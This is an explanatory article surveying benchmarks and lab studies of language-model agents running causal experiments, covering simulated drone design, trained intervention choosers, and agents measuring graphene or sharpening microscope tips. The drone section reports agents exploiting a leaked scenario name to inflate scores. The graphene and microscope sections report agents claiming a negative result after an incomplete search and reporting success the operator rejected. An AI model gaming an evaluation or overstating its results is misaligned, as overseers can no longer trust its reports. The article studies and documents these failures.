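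The systems contain traps that cause anyone who relies on correlations to fail. In some systems, a control improves the reported output but not the true output, which the agent never sees. For four of the 12 models, the table shows the percentage of 54 systems in which the model reached each stage on its first run.

| Stage | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
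| Tested a relevant control on its own | 94 | 91 | 59 | 50 |
| Also tested it in the helpful direction | 89 | 87 | 44 | 43 |
| Tried a fix that works | 50 | 44 | 39 | 4 |
| Recommended a fix that works | 50 | 50 | 39 | 6 |
| Also explained the cause correctly | 41 | 43 | 17 | 2 |

Claude Opus 5.5 often failed to test the right control, while the GPT-6 models usually found it but missed the right dose or a second control that the fix needed. Averaged over three runs, GPT-6 Astra both fixed and explained 43% of the systems, compared with 32% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 17% for Claude Opus 5.5. Across all the models, only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation.

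No model repaired more than 6% of the systems that had two independent causes. A script ranked the controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them. It repaired 51% of all the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra, but could not explain the causes well.

### What the survivors have in common

A harder problem arises when the data leave out the cases that matter. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to design simulated drones. Each model decides how strongly to protect each of seven components, tests up to 200 drones, and submits a final design for a fleet of 1,000. It can inspect the damage only on drones that survive.

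In one group of scenarios, protecting the antenna makes a drone less likely to survive, because a working antenna gives off a signal that enemies can detect. Drones whose antennas break early are more likely to survive, so most of the survivors have broken antennas. This pattern makes protecting the antenna look sensible.

Another group of scenarios is based on a mistake from the 1850s. William Farr noticed that fewer Londoners died of cholera at higher elevations and concluded that altitude protected them, according to *Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026) by MBZUAI, the university behind the project. The real cause was contaminated water lower down.

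Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average survival rate of 68.0%. The best possible rate was between 78% and 85%, and leaving the starting design unchanged gave 49%. When the earlier records also covered lost drones, the average for all models rose from 63.8% to 72.5%, so the absence of these drones from the records explains much of the difficulty. Only 5–7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning in their written reports. Language models graded the reports and agreed only moderately on these scores, so the percentage is rough. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

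Some agents found the right setting and then abandoned it. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 lowered the antenna's protection to 5, saw 70% of the drones survive, and then submitted a design with protection set to 10. Other agents got around the experiments by using the scenario's name, which the simulator had accidentally exposed and which could reveal the trap. These agents gained 18.5 percentage points on average before the researchers removed the name, so a high score in those runs was not evidence of skill at experimenting.

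### Tools, checks and written procedures

Some of these failures have simple remedies. In CausaLab, agents left about half of their interventions unused in both successful and failed runs, and the failed runs usually ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data. Yang and colleagues added a step in which the agent checked its hypothesis against those data before answering. With four variables, this raised accuracy from 48% to 60%.

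Better record-keeping can also help. Agents in ACED normally get only their latest result and their own notes. Giving GPT-6 Astra the whole history raised the share of systems it both fixed and explained from 41% to 56%, but GPT-6.1 Sol did not improve with the same access.

On linear systems in Causal Discovery Bench, giving agents four basic statistical tools helped more than giving them a budget 125 times larger. The tools let the agents use observational data, which takes up little of the budget. This works because the systems have no hidden variables. If the lamp's log left out the voltage, the same tools would give the wrong slope, 1.5, with high confidence. Tools for checking causal graphs made no difference, since the agents rarely had a graph worth checking. On non-linear systems, a single curve-fitting tool worked better than a set of 16 tools.

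Liu and colleagues also limited how many cases an agent could buy at once. This stopped it from spending its budget on a few oversized experiments, and the share of systems it solved exactly rose from 21% to 64%. When given written instructions, three models that had run no controlled experiments began to run 2.7 to 4.5 per episode. They then solved 87%, 73% and 40% of the systems, so following the procedure did not make them equally good at using the results.

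### Training an agent to choose

Another approach is to train the agent to choose interventions. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) does this with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. At each step, the model proposes four interventions. The software tries all four on the simulated system and measures how much each would improve a separate network's estimates of the equations. It carries out the best one and trains the language model to prefer it to the worst. The training relies mostly on rankings because the improvements shrink about 500-fold as the estimates get better.

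On a system with five variables, ACE had a median error of 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard Bayesian method that picks the intervention expected to be most informative, and 2.21 for choosing interventions at random. ACE learned to make 99.8% of its interventions on the two causes of a collider, the variable whose equation was hardest to estimate.

The comparison somewhat favours ACE, because its budget doesn't count the trial interventions it uses during training. But those trials don't fully explain its advantage. When Cooper and Velasquez kept them and replaced the trained model's proposals with random ones, the average error was 2.10, about the same as for the simpler methods. The advantage was less stable on a system with 30 variables. ACE's best error during training averaged 1.95, against 5.80 for random choices, but its final error averaged 4.13 and varied enormously between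 runs.

ACE also receives the correct causal graph and learns only the equations. It could help an engineer measure the lamp's effect on the sensor efficiently once she knows the graph. An agent that doesn't know the graph still has to come up with the competing hypotheses.

### Proposing mechanisms and weighing them

Language models know many mechanisms that scientists have proposed, but they are often poor at calculating which experiment would distinguish them. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, splits the work. A language model writes candidate mechanisms as equations, and ordinary software does the rest:

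1. It fits each candidate to the data and gives it a weight.
2. It chooses the experiment on which the candidates, taking account of their weights, disagree most.
3. It runs the experiment and updates the weights.
4. If even the best candidate predicts poorly, it asks the language model for new ones.

In two of the three main tests, each candidate's weight is proportional to e^(−BIC/2), where BIC is a standard score that is lower for better fits and higher for extra parameters. With n measurements, adding a parameter that doesn't improve the fit divides a candidate's weight by √n, so after 15 measurements a candidate with one such parameter has about a quarter of the weight it would have without it.

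The last step matters because Bayesian updating can only shift weight among the candidates on the list. If the lamp affects the sensor in every candidate, no result will lead the agent to conclude that a hidden voltage explains everything. In one simulated chemical reaction, the error fell sharply only when the software requested more candidates and the language model generated a better one.

Murphy tested the method on simulated enzyme reactions, diabetic patients and neurons. For a given number of experiments, it generally predicted the results of new interventions more accurately than the other methods, including language models that predicted those results directly.

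Accurate predictions again did not guarantee the right mechanism. After 15 measurements of one reaction, the agent had found the correct law but had also multiplied it by factors for three inputs that had no effect, including acidity. Its predictions still passed the benchmark's accuracy test. Murphy acknowledges that passing such tests does not show that the model has identified the causes.

### Measuring graphene

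In a laboratory, unlike in a simulator, an agent's experiment may not run as requested, and researchers cannot look up the true mechanism afterwards. In *HERA*, Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that measures quantum devices made from graphene, which is carbon in sheets one atom thick. A stack's behavior depends on how each sheet is shifted relative to the one below. The agent had to determine this stacking order from the device's electrical resistance.

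People built the devices, wired and cooled them, set safety limits, and told the agent which stacking orders were possible. They also gave it software, scientific papers, and a library of 29 measurement recipes totaling about 45,000 words. The agent decided which measurements to take and over what ranges, wrote and ran the code, and interpreted the results.

The agent varied the magnetic field on a three-layer device and looked for oscillations in the resistance. ABA, one of the two possible stacking orders, should produce two frequencies, but the agent found only one. It worked out that its measurement could not have detected the other frequency, so it did not conclude that it was absent. It then measured the effective mass of the particles carrying the current, and the result also pointed to ABA.

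An expert had already measured this device and a four-layer one and sealed the answers. The agent agreed with the expert on both. One device had two possible answers and the other had three, so random guessing would get both right one time in six. The match alone is therefore modest evidence, and the experts' grading of the agent's reasoning is more informative.

Gomez and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 measure the four-layer device again, with and without the recipes. Both identified the stacking order correctly with the recipes. Without them, Opus 5 got it wrong, partly because it mistook an extra peak in the resistance for a different feature. Fable 5 got it right, but an expert judged two of its four lines of evidence wrong. In a larger test without equipment, six models repeatedly designed the main measurement, and the recipes improved the average design for every model.

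The recipes did not prevent every mistake. The four-layer device's extra peaks come from how electrons behave in its stacking order, but all the agents that measured it at first attributed them to two regions with different charge densities. In one session with the recipes, the final report identified the stacking order correctly but included the false explanation of the peaks.

The agent also made a more familiar mistake when Gomez and colleagues asked it to look for superconductivity in another device. In the second of six sessions, it reported finding none. It had raised the electric field across the device only to 0.60 volts per nanometre, and the superconducting region began just beyond that. The agent found the region after the operator pointed out that it had not searched the whole accessible range. The researchers then added an instruction to the recipe that an agent should cover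 that range before reporting a negative result.

### Sharpening a microscope tip

An intervention can also change something the agent can't observe. A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a metal tip over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. The microscope shows individual atoms clearly only if the tip ends in a single stable point. To repair a bad tip, operators apply voltage pulses or push it gently into the surface, then take another image to see whether the tip got better or worse.

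Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, taught language-model agents to run their own experiments. People supplied the training, the permitted commands, and the measurements that the software took after each command. The agents decided where to move the tip, how to treat it, and when it was ready. In two runs without human help after the start, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired a tip in 71 minutes and Claude Opus 5 repaired another in 116 minutes. A human expert confirmed both results from the final images.

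During the second run, the agent applied two identical 5-volt pulses to the tip. The first made it worse and the second made it sharper. The tip's shape had changed between the pulses, so the same intervention had a different effect.

The agents were less successful when a fault was unexpected. The researchers deliberately bent one tip without telling the agent. The agent first reported success, which the operator rejected, and later suggested that the tip had a persistent second point, but it never worked out that the tip was bent. A human operator also failed to repair this tip, and the measurements may not have been enough to identify the problem.

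In another run, the agent couldn't find a clean area of the sample and suggested replacing or reshaping the tip. Instead, a person rotated the sample by 120 degrees, which the agent could not do. The agent then finished in 29 minutes with one mild treatment, so the tip had probably been nearly ready all along.

The motor that moves the tip across the sample also jammed. An agent that didn't know this guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal onto the surrounding glue, and commanded larger movements. Even after the operator explained the jam and increased the motor's voltage, 6,000 steps moved the tip only about 6.5 nanometres in the intended direction. The agent still finished the task, and the final image passed the expert's check.

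### Testing the agent's explanation

That image confirmed that the tip worked, but it did not test the agent's original, incorrect explanation of the motor's behaviour. Similarly, the expert's sealed answer could confirm the graphene's stacking order without testing the claim about two regions. Researchers can compare an explanation with the true equations in a simulator, but in a laboratory they need another experiment for which the agent's explanation and a rival one predict different results.

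To test whether the motor was jammed, the agent could have imaged a few recognisable defects, commanded a known number of motor steps, and imaged the area again. The same defects would reappear almost where they had been if the motor was jammed, but would be gone if it was working and had carried the tip onto the glue. Cheng and colleagues made essentially this comparison after the run, using images the agent had already taken.

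For the graphene, the agent could measure the resistance between different pairs of contacts. If two regions caused the peaks, a pair of contacts within one region should show only that region's peak. If the peaks came from the stacking order, every pair should show them at about the same charge density.

The claim that a pulse sharpened the tip is harder to test, because the tip might have changed anyway while it moved or scanned. Each time the agent planned a pulse, the software could decide at random whether to apply it or only move the tip to the pulse site and back. Someone who didn't know which option the software had chosen would then compare images from before and after. If the tip improved half the time with a pulse and a fifth of the time without one, about 36 trials of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
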